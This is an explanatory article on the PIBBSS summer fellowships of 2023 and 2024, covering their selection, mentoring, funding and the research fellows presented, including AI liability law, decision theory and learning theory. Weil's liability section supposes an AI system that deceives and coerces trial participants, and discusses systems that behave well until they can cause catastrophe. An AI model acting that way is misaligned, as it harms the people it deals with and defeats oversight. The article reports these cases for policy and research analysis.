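# The PIBBSS Summer Research Fellowships of 2023 and 2024 and Their Symposia

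## What is the PIBBSS fellowship, and what did its 2022 pilot leave to improve?

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) is an organisation that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Its main programme is a fellowship of about three months. Each fellow, typically a doctoral or postdoctoral researcher in a field such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology or philosophy, works full-time on a project with a mentor who does alignment research. The first fellowship was a pilot in summer 2022. *Apply to the Inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship* (2026) reports more than 73 alumni since then and announces the first cohort in the Southern Hemisphere, due to start in Cape Town in November 2026. The second and third fellowships, in 2023 and 2024, each led up to a public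 online symposium where the fellows presented their work.

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Agent foundations is theoretical alignment work on what agents, goals and rational decisions are, often without reference to any existing machine. Prosaic alignment is alignment work on systems built with current machine-learning methods, in the expectation that advanced AI will be an extension of them. Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network computes internally. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues gave a practical reason for interpretability work in *December 2021*, a report on grants by the Long-Term Future Fund: people could audit a network before deploying it.

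### The case for looking outside the field

At the time of the pilot, alignment researchers worried most about AI systems that nobody had yet built, so they could not test them directly. Some experimented on existing machine-learning systems and hoped the findings would carry over to stronger ones. Others used decision theory and similar tools to reason about how idealised agents would behave in the limit. PIBBSS's founders saw another source of evidence that few people were using. Brains, evolving populations, markets and social institutions already learn, adapt and pursue something like goals, and some findings from the disciplines that study them might also hold for artificial systems. *PIBBSS* (Ammann, 2022), a short wiki entry by one of the organisers, defined the initiative's aim as moving knowledge from those fields into AI alignment.

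The founders called this a bet. It depends on the assumption that intelligent behaviour follows principles which vary little with the material or scale of the system. In support, they cited Herbert Simon, the economist and computer scientist, who had observed that quite different mechanisms can do the same job in the same surroundings, so one can often predict what a system will do while knowing little about its insides. In Simon's example, current from a nuclear plant and current from a windmill obey the same equations. The founders held that intelligence is mostly like electricity in this respect. A sceptic who thinks that the details of a network's training decide most of what matters about its behaviour will expect little help from ecology.

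The founders acknowledged that analogies between natural and artificial systems hold only up to a point, which researchers have to find by experiment or formal argument. They expected to learn from the failures as well. For example, firms in a market pursue profit, which is a proxy for the value they provide to people, much as a training score is a proxy for what a designer wants. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises hard for it. Yet markets still provide people with a good deal of value. Finding out why might suggest a safeguard for AI systems or show where the analogy fails.

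Alignment researchers were already drawing such comparisons. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had used human evolution to explain how a trained system could acquire goals other than the one its training rewarded. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but the humans it produced want many other things. The founders found that these comparisons lacked depth. Few alignment researchers had time to learn a second field properly, while most experts in that field had never heard of alignment and had no professional reason to work on it. A fellowship could pay the experts to spend a summer with alignment researchers.

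One of the sample projects in the founders' early material applied ecology to a debate about AI. Ecosystems with plenty of energy, such as rainforests, hold many species, and a large number of these get their food in relatively simple ways. Where energy is scarce, there are fewer species, and several of them are more versatile foragers. AI researchers were then debating whether to expect single general-purpose agents or a collection of specialised services. If the ecological pattern held widely and ecologists had a formal model of it, researchers might be able to use the model to predict how the supply of computing power would affect which outcome was more likely. The fellow was to find out whether the pattern did hold widely and whether such a model existed.

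The founders also wrote down in advance how the scheme might fail. The analogies could be shallow, and researchers might discover this only after a lot of work. The founders' main precaution was to have alignment researchers propose the projects, so that nobody would pursue a comparison unless a prospective mentor wanted the answer enough to spend time on it. The researcher and mentor could then catch each other's mistakes. Interdisciplinary work might also be too hard, and the founders' only answer to this was to try it.

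### The 2022 pilot

The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, gave $305,000 for the pilot, or about $15,000 for each fellow who eventually took part. Bergal and colleagues explained that the fund made the grant mainly because of the strength of the mentors who had signed up. Their main reservation was that fellows with little background in AI safety might do one summer's work and then go back to their own fields. The fund made the grant partly to find out whether that would happen.

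The call for applications, *What can we learn from biological and social systems about designing beneficial AI systems?*, invited people from evolutionary biology, neuroscience, linguistics, sociology, political economy, legal theory and several other fields. The organisers received 121 applications, set work tasks for about 60 applicants, interviewed about 40 and accepted 20. About five fellows came from philosophy, about four from neuroscience and cognitive science, about four from physics and complex systems, and about three from biology. The rest were two economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. Six of the 20 had almost no prior exposure to AI risk, ten knew of it but had not encountered the technical discussion, and only four had encountered that discussion.

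Fourteen mentors guided the fellows over 12 weeks, from mid-June to early September. Fellows received $3,000 a month, plus help with travel and accommodation, and could work from anywhere or from a shared office in Prague. Before the program started, they joined a six-week reading group on AI risk. The first of two retreats, held near Oxford at the beginning of the summer, combined introductory sessions on AI risk with lectures on information theory and on reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward. At the second, held near Prague a few weeks before the end, fellows presented their progress and practised working through scientific disagreements. Between the retreats, they had a talk about every two weeks, weekly check-ins and varying amounts of individual research support.

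The fellows' projects fell into six areas. The organisers gave most of the numbers of fellows as approximate.

| Area | Fellows | Projects | Typical subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 5 | 4 | Concepts of agency, optimisation and cognition |
| Alignment of complex systems | 4 | 3 | Adaptive behaviour in systems of many kinds and sizes |
| Digital minds and brain-inspired alignment | 2 | 2 | The workings and moral status of minds, including artificial ones |
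| Foundations of prosaic alignment | 5 | 5 | Learning human values, interpretability, deception by machines |
| Ethics of machine learning | 2 | 2 | Effects of AI on knowledge and society |
| Experimental prosaic alignment | 2 | 2 | Machine-learning experiments and engineering |

### Why the conceptual projects went more smoothly

The organisers reported that projects in the first three areas in the table made valuable progress most consistently. These nine projects were conceptual and concerned the foundations of intelligent behaviour in general. About half of them gained what the organisers called research momentum. The organisers published no matching figure for the prosaic projects, but reported that progress there was more uneven and that mentors were less enthusiastic afterwards. This contrast is better treated as an impression than a measurement, because there were few projects in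 either group and the organisers judged both, though they did offer an explanation for it.

This was because agent foundations shares vocabulary and many of its questions with decision theory, information theory and cognitive science, so a fellow from one of those fields could begin almost at once. In *Formal Philosophy and Alignment Possible Projects*, for example, two alignment researchers and two doctoral students in logic and philosophy of science set out ideas they had developed together in the weeks before the summer. They went on to examine expected utility. An agent maximises expected utility if it always picks the option whose possible outcomes it values most on average, weighting each by how likely it thinks that outcome is. Economists and philosophers commonly use this as their account of a rational agent. The team worried that the account predicts almost nothing on its own, since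 one can describe nearly any object as a maximiser, even a rock, by saying that it prefers to sit still.

They tried to fix this with a definition by the alignment researcher Alex Flint, in which an optimising system tends towards a small set of end states from a wide range of starting points, even if something knocks it off course. This definition excludes the rock. The team assigned probabilities and utilities to the whole paths that a system might take through its possible states, and hoped to prove that the system becomes a more robust optimiser as the agent inside it gains more actions to choose from. When they wrote up the work, they had a framework but no theorem. They had also run into a puzzle about the word "small". Probability is the natural way to measure the size of a set of outcomes, but a good optimiser makes its target probable, and therefore not small. The puzzle would suit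 a philosophy seminar, and the two students needed no new language to work on it.

By contrast, a biologist who wanted to apply evolutionary theory to a particular behaviour of a trained neural network first had to say what in the network corresponded to a population, to selection or to fitness. The organisers found that no existing account of this correspondence was rich enough. Fellows on prosaic projects therefore had to work out such correspondences themselves, which required a good understanding of machine learning. The prosaic projects that succeeded tended strongly to be those of fellows who already knew machine learning.

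This left the organisers with an uncomfortable trade-off. Their fellows had struggled most with prosaic alignment, the area closest to any practical method for making AI safe. The organisers conceded that the conceptual work would help mostly indirectly, by improving people's foresight about how AI systems behave and by informing later work on interpretability and on how to specify goals.

### The organisers' verdict, and the faults they named

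The organisers judged that six to ten of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research. The work that excited them most included studies of how brains shape their own reward signals, of goal-directed behaviour as a dynamical system, and of how well people could withstand manipulation by future AI. They thought the programme had made a real difference to 12 fellows, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk beforehand. The fund had worried that such people would drift away. The organisers had seen no evidence of this but admitted that it was largely too early to tell. The summer led to three to five longer collaborations between fellows and mentors, and one fellow began organising a workshop on AI risk for a 2023 conference on artificial life.

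Ten of the mentors filled in a survey. Eight said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done, and six of those said it was better. This is the most useful figure in the evaluation because mentors' time was scarce and the projects were largely their own proposals. But it reflects the opinions of ten people who had chosen to take part, and it concerns the value of their time more than the quality of the research.

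The organisers were fairly happy with the fellows' thinking, but the first fault they listed was that too little of it had been written up for others to read by the end of the summer. They attributed this partly to competing academic incentives, since a journal paper does more for a fellow's university career than a forum post but takes far longer to produce. Academic commitments could also reduce the time fellows spent on their projects or skew their choice of topic. The machine learning teaching had been too weak to get the prosaic projects going. Recruitment had gone well in philosophy, physics and the brain sciences but poorly in theoretical social sciences such as legal theory and political economy, although the call for applications had named both. Fellows with little research experience had struggled more, and the organisers thought more structure would have helped them.

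When the organisers published this assessment, a reader asked why they had not linked to the projects they praised, and another guessed that there was nothing to link to yet. The organisers replied that individual projects lay outside the scope of their review. They added that some teams had submitted manuscripts to academic venues, while others were still working and wanted to publish later, or were checking whether publication might be hazardous. Some projects had served mainly to inform the mentor's own research. One of the two teams on goal-directed behaviour had posted updates publicly, and anyone with a professional interest in evaluating the projects could ask to discuss a more detailed report, under some restrictions on sharing it. Each reason for delay was reasonable on its own, but together they left outsiders unable to check the figure of six to ten, because the organisers had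 not said which fellows they were counting or what they had counted as progress.

The organisers applied for funding to run the fellowship again, and planned to offer more help with publishing, teach machine learning better and be more cautious about applicants with competing obligations. In January 2023, Ammann and Nesic (2023) wrote in *Announcing the 2023 PIBBSS Summer Research Fellowship* that they were pleased with the pilot overall, and set a 5 February deadline for applications to the second round.

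## How did selection, mentoring and working conditions change in 2023 and 2024?

The second fellowship ran from mid-June to mid-September 2023 and the third from June to September 2024. Both kept the pilot's basic arrangement, but the organisers brought the fellows together for longer, asked them for written reports during the programme, and ended each summer with a public symposium. They also admitted fewer people each time.

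| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 121 | Not published | Not published |
| Fellows | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Mentors | 14 | 11 | Not published, at least 9 |
| Place | Anywhere, or a shared office in Prague | Remote at first, then Prague | London |
| Time together | Optional | Six weeks | Three months |
| Retreats | Two | Two | One, at the start |
| Project reports | None | Three | Yes, number not published |
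| Public symposium | None | Yes, about 170 visitors | Yes, attendance not published |

Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić ran the 2023 edition and reviewed it in *Retrospective* (Nora and Dusan, 2024), which they signed with first names only. The review drew on a longer internal report from the previous September. The 2024 figures come from a shorter retrospective by PIBBSS, which offered the full version to funders. Nine mentors answered one of its survey questions, which is why the table gives a minimum. Of the 12 fellows that year, one worked part-time, and another was a journalist who spent the summer studying AI safety to write about it later.

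### Selection

Nešić described the selection process in 2024, in an online reply to a donor. Applicants first sent a CV and a letter of motivation. Board members, alumni, mentors and others who knew PIBBSS well read these. Applicants who passed this stage did a work trial, which included writing a research proposal. After interviews, the organisers looked for a mentor for each remaining candidate. Lucas Teixeira, who became research director that year, said the mentors made the final decisions.

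According to Nešić, the organisers had raised their standards as the fellowship grew more popular, so the number of people passing the first stage had not changed in two years. That implies a falling pass rate, but nobody outside PIBBSS can calculate it without application figures for 2023 or 2024. The 2024 cohort was a third smaller than the 2023 cohort. If the same number of people passed the first stage in both years, either the later stages became harder to pass or more candidates dropped out.

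Nora and Dusan reported that fellows' average research experience rose by about three years between 2022 and 2023, and that the typical fellow was now finishing a doctorate or already a postdoctoral researcher. This addressed a problem in the pilot, where the least experienced fellows had struggled. The 2023 cohort included an assistant professor of law, but the organisers still found it easier to recruit from neuroscience, dynamical systems and evolutionary theory than from the study of social systems.

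Average seniority rose again in 2024, though PIBBSS did not say by how much, and the cohort included an assistant professor of mathematics. PIBBSS credited the greater seniority with more sophisticated and complete research. That may be right, but the 2024 fellows also had a full-time programme director and twice as long in a shared office, and the retrospective contains no evidence to separate the effects of these changes.

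Nešić was replying to Ryan Kidd, a donor who helps run MATS, another mentored research programme in AI safety. Kidd had given $25,000 in response to a funding request that PIBBSS posted on Manifund, a website for charitable funding. One of his reservations was that he had not examined how PIBBSS chose its fellows. MATS had found selection hard, and he suspected that choosing among speculative projects in basic research was hard too. He urged PIBBSS to publish its methods for selecting applicants and setting research priorities, and to ask for feedback on them.

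Clem von Stengel, who led the 2024 fellowship, agreed that this was important and said that PIBBSS did not do it very well. Von Stengel also wanted comments from researchers outside AI safety. In his reply, Nešić publicly gave the order of the stages, but not the criteria readers applied at each one. He defended the system as adequate for the fellowship's size but conceded that it would have to become more robust if the programme grew.

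### Mentors, and fellows without one

The 2023 fellowship had 11 mentors for 18 fellows. Most mentors took one fellow, some took two, and a handful of fellows had no mentor. Nora and Dusan said they allowed this only if they were excited about the proposed research and had enough evidence that the fellow could work independently. They judged afterwards that it had essentially worked well, and saw it as a partial remedy for the shortage of experienced alignment researchers with time to supervise. They did not name the unmentored fellows, so readers cannot compare those fellows' results with the others'.

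Some of the mentors' comments support the idea. One wrote that a fellow had needed very little guidance and had sent pages of mathematical and philosophical insights every week. Another spent most meetings hearing what the fellow had found, then offered encouragement and contacts. Fellows this capable might have managed alone, though an introduction from an established researcher helps a newcomer a lot. Other mentors valued the arrangement for themselves. One worked at a university where almost nobody studied alignment and was glad to have two people to discuss ideas with. Another had spent a week with the fellows in Prague and wished it had been longer. The organisers picked these comments from their final survey and published no totals, so the comments don't show how common such good pairings were.

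In 2024, six of eight mentors rated the outcome of their project at seven out of ten or higher. Eight of nine said they were "pretty likely" or "somewhat likely" to want to mentor again, a figure that combines enthusiastic mentors with lukewarm ones. PIBBSS also reported that a majority considered the mentoring more useful than their typical work. In the pilot's survey, six of ten mentors had said that the fellowship was a better use of their time than the alternative. These last two results are close, and with so few respondents they are not evidence that mentoring improved or got worse.

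### Project reports

After a pilot that had produced little written research, the organisers asked each fellow in 2023 for three reports, at the start, middle and end of the summer. The reports covered the project's goal, plan and progress, and its "theory of change", an account of how the results would help to reduce the risk from AI. Fellows also wrote a "pre-mortem", in which they imagined that the project had failed and worked out the likely reasons.

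These questions suit researchers who are new to a field. A neuroscientist may know how to carry out an analysis but have only a vague idea of why an alignment researcher would want the result. A fellow who has to explain this in the first weeks still has time to change course. The organisers believed that the reports had increased the amount and quality of the written research. Their list of the 18 fellows' projects gives some support to this, since it marks only one fellow as having submitted no written work, although submitting work to the organisers is a lower bar than publishing it.

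The symposium at the end gave fellows a second deadline, when they had to present their work to an audience. Recordings of many talks went online, so outsiders could now see what most fellows had worked on without waiting for a paper.

### From Prague to London

Fellows worked remotely for the first half of the 2023 programme, apart from an opening retreat, and took part in reading groups on AI risk. For the remaining six weeks, the organisers provided accommodation and a shared office in Prague. Some of the mentors and other AI safety researchers attended each of the two retreats, which lasted four or five days. Nora and Dusan thought that having everyone in one place had significantly helped the research and fellows' motivation. One fellow reported writing most of a paper of more than 70 pages in those six weeks.

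In 2024 the residency covered the whole three months and took place at LISA, a London workspace where fellows sat among many other people working on AI safety. Fellows liked the free meals and the atmosphere, and one said working there was better than working at home or in an office with no connection to alignment.

The organisers dropped the closing retreat to save money, although PIBBSS had advertised "retreats" in the plural when it invited applications. The closing retreat had usually taken place just before the symposium. The organisers later wrote that a clean ending to the programme was more valuable than they had expected, and that they would try to hold a closing retreat again if they could afford one.

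The feedback in 2024 also included a need for better cohesion within the cohort, even though these fellows had spent about twice as long together as those of 2023. The setting is a likelier cause than the lack of a retreat at the end of the summer, which cannot explain weak ties in July. The 2023 fellows had lived and worked as a group in Prague, while LISA offered the 2024 fellows plenty of other company. PIBBSS did report that the 2024 fellows were better integrated with the wider AI safety community. If this explanation is right, the contacts that London offered somewhat reduced cohesion within the cohort.

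Fellows and mentors also asked for more structured help after the fellowship and more technical support with experiments. The pilot had a similar technical weakness in its machine learning teaching.

### Staff and money

Ammann and Nešić shared the work of organising the 2023 fellowship, which took the equivalent of one and a half full-time jobs. Outside collaborators helped to assess applications and run the reading groups. For 2024, PIBBSS hired von Stengel, who had been an affiliate and a mentor, as dedicated programme director. Von Stengel invited researchers from around London to regular events for the fellows, and some fellows rated these highly. The appointment also meant that the fellowship had someone to run it while PIBBSS changed leaders. Teixeira and Nešić took over the day-to-day direction of PIBBSS from Ammann at about the time the 2024 programme began.

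The Long-Term Future Fund had paid for the pilot. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, gave $239,000 for the second fellowship. Later that year the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) recommended $186,000 from the investor Jaan Tallinn for PIBBSS as a whole. Both funds contributed to the 2024 fellowship, along with the Cooperative AI Fund and the Foresight Institute, but PIBBSS did not publish the amounts.

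In its request on Manifund, PIBBSS estimated that one more fellow would cost about $30,000 for three months. The pilot's grant had averaged about $15,000 per fellow. Comparing the cost of an extra place with an average is rough, but a residency in London is bound to cost more than a stipend and an optional desk in Prague. PIBBSS asked for $3 million for all its work over 18 months, including a fellowship for 20 people. With a minimum budget of $1.2 million for a year, it would have offered ten places. Gavin Leech, who had volunteered on the admissions team, commented that as far as he knew, PIBBSS usually had less than a year's money in hand despite its long-term strategy.

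### The affiliate programme

The three-month fellowship gave fellows little time to enter a new field and finish a piece of research in it. In late 2023 PIBBSS announced a second programme, for affiliates who had already entered the field. The first affiliates began in January 2024 and received $5,000 a month for six months, with a possible extension to a year or more.

A fellow could arrive knowing little about AI risk and rely on a mentor to find a suitable problem, but an affiliate needed a strong understanding of the field from the start, evidence of good research judgement, and their own research agenda. Instead of a mentor, affiliates had a contact at PIBBSS whom they typically spoke to every two weeks. They submitted a report each quarter and attended retreats about as often. They could live anywhere, and some kept their existing research posts.

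PIBBSS also selected affiliates differently from fellows. Nešić said that it found affiliates through personal recommendations and small public rounds, and gave much more weight to a record of excellent research. Teixeira said that PIBBSS accepted more variation in the results of the fellowship. The choice of affiliates was closer to his own research tastes and those of the colleagues who supported them. Public rounds were small because there were few places. PIBBSS expected to take four to six people in the first round, at about $35,000 each for six months, and said it would have made at least two more offers with more funding.

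Some 2023 fellows became affiliates, so the new affiliate programme let PIBBSS keep promising fellows working after the summer. It could do this for only a few, as PIBBSS had five affiliates in early 2024 and three a year later.

### The 2025 and 2026 editions

The 2025 fellowship kept the three-month summer format and the focus on doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. On 9 January 2025, while applications were open, PIBBSS added a track for research on cooperation in AI systems. This fitted its plan, described in the 2024 retrospective, to look for funding tied to particular research directions. The cohort grew again, to 17 fellows. According to Manifund, they were based at a shared workspace that Manifund runs.

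Much more money was available by 2025. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) lists three grants for the fellowship, which Open Philanthropy recommended in April 2025. They total $1,686,290, about seven times Good Ventures' 2023 grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes a further $1,014,000 for PIBBSS, but $994,000 of this was a pledge to match donations from others.

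The organisation has since changed its name to Principles of Intelligence, but the fellowship is still called PIBBSS. The fellowship returned to London in summer 2026. Principles of Intelligence offered fellows $4,000 a month and help with housing, compared with $3,000 a month in the pilot. That summer it also worked on a separate fellowship with Iliad, which runs training in technical alignment. Iliad's *Announcement* describes that fellowship as a successor to a pilot residency the two organisations had run together.

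For the Cape Town cohort, whose programme runs until February 2027, PIBBSS planned for about 20 fellows and promised opening and closing retreats and a symposium. The stipend was again $3,000 a month, but fellows also received accommodation, a return flight and meals on working days. This time the call for applications set out the stages of selection. Applicants sent a CV and a personal statement, and could add samples of their work. They did not need a project in mind, because the interviews that followed were partly for developing a proposal and finding a mentor.

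## What did the 2023 fellows present, and what came of it?

The first symposium took place online over four evenings, from 19 to 22 September 2023, and had about 170 visitors. PIBBSS scheduled 15 talks, three or four an evening, each lasting 30 minutes including questions. Afterwards each speaker moved to a breakout room, where visitors could continue the discussion. PIBBSS lacked permission to post recordings of some talks.

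Erin Cooper, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and Sambita Modak were not on the programme. Cooper was also the only fellow who had submitted no written work, but the other two had each carried out several studies. In the list of projects that Nora and Dusan released the following year, only Gabriel Weil's paper on liability is labelled "published". Its later influence is also the easiest to trace.

### Liability for disasters that nearly happened

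Weil was an assistant professor at Touro Law Center who had worked mainly on climate law. His project concerned tort law, which lets people sue over harms other than broken contracts. A company that deploys a dangerous AI system keeps the profit, while most of the possible harm would fall on other people. Weil wanted to make companies pay for that harm so that they would weigh it as if it were their own.

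Compensation alone cannot achieve this for the largest risks. Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which nobody could collect damages. There might be no courts left, or the damages might bankrupt the company. In episode *28* (2024) of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research, he said that, as he understood it, insurance policies tend to be capped at around $10 billion.

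Weil proposed two changes. The first was strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Under ordinary negligence law, victims have to point to a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury. That is difficult when nobody knows how to make such systems safe, and courts don't count "not building it" as a precaution. American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, and Weil thought they could treat the training and deployment of some AI systems the same way.

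The second change concerned punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. Weil wanted courts to award them when an AI system did limited harm in a way that suggested it could easily have caused a catastrophe. Courts could then make the company pay for the risk it had taken, which might be impossible after a catastrophe.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) illustrates this with a hypothetical case. An AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

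The general formula is in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024):

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff, and N is the expected harm that no court could make the company pay for, here $2 billion. CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the company's conduct. In the example, each trial participant's share of that total is one hundredth. EP measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average of that measure over all the compensable harms. EP and EA are equal in the example, but if precautions against deceiving trial participants did only half as much as the average to prevent a catastrophe, each award would fall to $10 million. Weil included the ratio of EP to EA because companies might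 otherwise suppress small, embarrassing failures without reducing the larger danger.

The main objection is that there may be too few of these near misses, or "warning shots", because a very capable system might behave well until it could do enormous damage. In Weil's example, the company expects to pay the full $2 billion only if a near miss is certain. If the chance were one in ten, the expected compensable harm, CT, would be $1 million, and the formula would raise each award tenfold to $200 million. A hundred such awards would total $20 billion, about twice the limit that Weil gave for insurance. As warning shots become rarer, the required awards grow until they too are impossible to collect.

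Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, put the objection to Weil. Weil replied that companies only have to expect that a near miss is likely, and if that makes them careful enough, nobody ever has to sue. Even if one system would give no warning, he said, a slightly different one might, and a developer could not be sure in advance which it had built. He also wanted legislatures to require liability insurance, so that a cautious insurer would have to approve each risky deployment. He conceded that if developers and their insurers were confident that no warning shots were coming, they might still take too much risk, and other policies would be needed.

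Other critics preferred regulation. In the online legal publication Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should play an important but secondary role, partly as a stopgap until governments regulate. Weil answered that a regulator has to know which precautions work, whereas liability leaves companies to find out. Weil also argued that a jury has better evidence than a regulator writing rules in advance, because it has seen how a particular system failed.

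Weil acknowledged considerable obstacles in existing law. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. He thought courts should change this but expected it would take legislation.

Legislators in Rhode Island took up part of the idea. *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2025) describes a bill to make developers liable for accidental harm to people other than an AI system's user, and quotes Weil in support. Developers could avoid liability by showing that the system had met the standard of care for a human doing the same task, a less strict rule than Weil's. The announcement did not mention punitive damages or insurance. Representative Lauren Carson and three colleagues introduced another AI liability bill, *H 8052* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026),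 on 27 February 2026, and it went to the House Judiciary Committee. According to Harvard College (2026), Weil was due to speak there the same day on the full framework, including punitive damages.

### Deciding before you know

Two fellows worked on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Martín Soto's project started from updateless decision theory. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* credits Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov with inventing it. The thought experiment counterfactual mugging shows how the theory differs from ordinary reasoning. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if Omega predicts you would have paid on tails.

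Once the coin lands tails, paying gains you nothing, so an agent that reasons from what it has just learned will refuse. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average, half of $10,000 minus half of $100. An updateless agent pays because it keeps to the policy that looks best from its starting beliefs. This also helps it resist simple forms of blackmail, since a policy of giving in attracts blackmailers.

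Soto wanted a version for facts that an agent learns by thinking. Suppose Omega uses the millionth digit of pi instead of the coin, and pays out if the digit is even. An agent that has not calculated the digit can treat it as a coin toss. After calculating it, a logically updateless agent should still follow the policy it would have chosen before. Standard probability theory cannot represent the agent's earlier uncertainty, because it assigns every mathematical truth a probability of one from the start. The agent must also consider what would happen if an odd digit were even, although any arithmetic in which that is true contradicts itself. And if the agent chooses a policy after very little thought, it may choose a bad one.

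Soto looked for an algorithm to meet a list of informally stated requirements, and mapped which requirements were compatible. The resulting algorithm met many of them but not some important ones. Soto drew general conclusions about updateless theories from this, and returned to the subject in a post for lay readers, *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. In a comment on that post, Soto agreed that updateless agents can still learn. They may plan to let a later action depend on later information, unless their starting beliefs suggest that other agents would exploit this. Their behavior therefore depends heavily on their starting beliefs, which are hard to specify in the logical case.

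Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, has continued this line of work. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which credits conversations with Soto and others, examines what happens if Omega comes back a week later and asks for money again on the same coin toss. The agent pays again, although it has known the result for a week, because its original beliefs still give even odds. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketched conditions under which agents using several versions of the theory would keep their properties over time. Demski's later essay *Coherent Care* still defends the theory's appeal without presenting it as perfect.

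Cecilia Wood also asked whether an agent keeps its properties. An AI system that can act on the world can in principle rewrite its own code. Everitt, Filan and colleagues had found in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that this is harmless if the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its present goals. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, the usual one, takes an agent's preferences as fixed. Wood studied agents that can choose to change their own utility function or how they make decisions, and found that modelling them requires a broader framework.

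Wood then applied the framework to agents that optimise less aggressively. A quantiliser, for example, picks at random from the better actions available, perhaps the top tenth, which makes it less likely to choose something extreme. Designers need such an agent to stay mild, and *Reflective stability* gives an example of how this can fail. A satisficer, which accepts any option that is good enough, might build another satisficer, but it might equally build a maximiser, because the maximiser's results would also be good enough.

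An unnamed mentor told the organisers that a fellow had proved two theorems. One showed that a weak form of reflective stability is equivalent to dynamic consistency, meaning that an agent's later choices match its earlier plans. The other gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a strong form. Both theorems fit the title of Wood's talk, *Beyond vNM: Self-modification and Reflective Stability*, but the organisers did not name the fellow.

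### Does training follow the geometry?

Guillaume Corlouer tested whether singular learning theory applies to the kind of learning that AI developers use. The theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes Bayesian learning, in which a learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of a model's parameters and revises those probabilities as data arrive. Classical statistics assumes that near the best setting, the error rises in every direction. This assumption fails for neural networks, because many settings can give the same behaviour and the error may be almost flat in some directions.

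A model with one parameter, w, shows the effect. An error of w² stays below 0.0001 over a range 0.02 wide, while an error of w⁴ does so over a range 0.2 wide, ten times wider. A Bayesian learner adds up probability over all the settings that fit well, so it favours the flatter minimum. The theory measures this with the learning coefficient, λ, which is 1/2 for the first minimum and 1/4 for the second. With n data points, the penalty for each minimum is about λ log n. For 10,000 points, the penalty is 4.6 for the steep minimum and 2.3 for the flat one, so the flat one is roughly ten times as probable if both fit equally well, and this ratio grows with more data.

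Developers instead train networks with stochastic gradient descent, which starts from one setting and repeatedly takes a small step that reduces the error on a random sample of the data. It never compares the sizes of whole regions. If it still ended up where the Bayesian theory predicts, researchers could use the geometry of the error to understand what a network has learned.

Corlouer simulated many runs of gradient descent on models with one or two parameters and randomly generated data. Theory and simulation agreed when a run left a regular, bowl-shaped region for a singular one, but seemed to disagree when a run got stuck in a singular region. Singular regions affected how quickly training converged and made a run much less likely to escape to another region, even where the theory favoured the other region. Flatness attracts a Bayesian learner, but it can trap gradient descent by leaving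 it little slope to follow. A simulation of limited length can't show whether a trapped run would have escaped eventually. The models are also far simpler than a language model, though their small size lets a researcher know exactly what the theory predicts.

Mathematicians have since tried to close the gap. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) relates gradient descent to Bayesian learning through the fractal geometry of the error. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies descent with small steps and added noise. Its methods do not immediately extend to more general kinds of noise, and the many networks with non-analytic activation functions would need a separate theory. In September 2026, *Math for AI safety* still called it a central open question whether the theory's geometry predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects.

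### Learning a community's rules by watching

Ninell Oldenburg asked how an artificial agent could fit into a society without being told the rules. Oldenburg's agents assume that the others around them share a set of rules, and infer those rules from what the others do and don't do.

Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 10% chance of a rule against picking apples on other people's land (the numbers here are invented). The newcomer expects people to leave the apples alone 95% of the time if the rule exists and 50% of the time if it doesn't. After five people walk past the apples, the newcomer's estimate that the rule exists rises to about 73%. If a sixth person then picks one, it falls to about 22%. A few observations are enough to learn a rule that people keep, but one violation changes the estimate much more than one act of compliance.

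Oldenburg built a simulated environment with many such agents, in which newcomers could infer the rules of an existing population. Oldenburg also tested whether agents who began with different beliefs would converge on a stable set of shared rules. Agents who believe in a rule follow it, which gives others more evidence that it exists. The simulated institutions included property and payment for work that benefited everyone. Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan published the research in 2024 at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems, and reported that groups did converge.

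The assumption of shared rules makes learning fast, but it can also mislead an agent. People may leave apples alone because they are sour, not because a rule forbids taking them. The method also doesn't distinguish good rules from bad ones, so agents that learn this way would uphold an unjust custom as readily as a fair one.

### The other projects

Several fellows worked on theories of agency:

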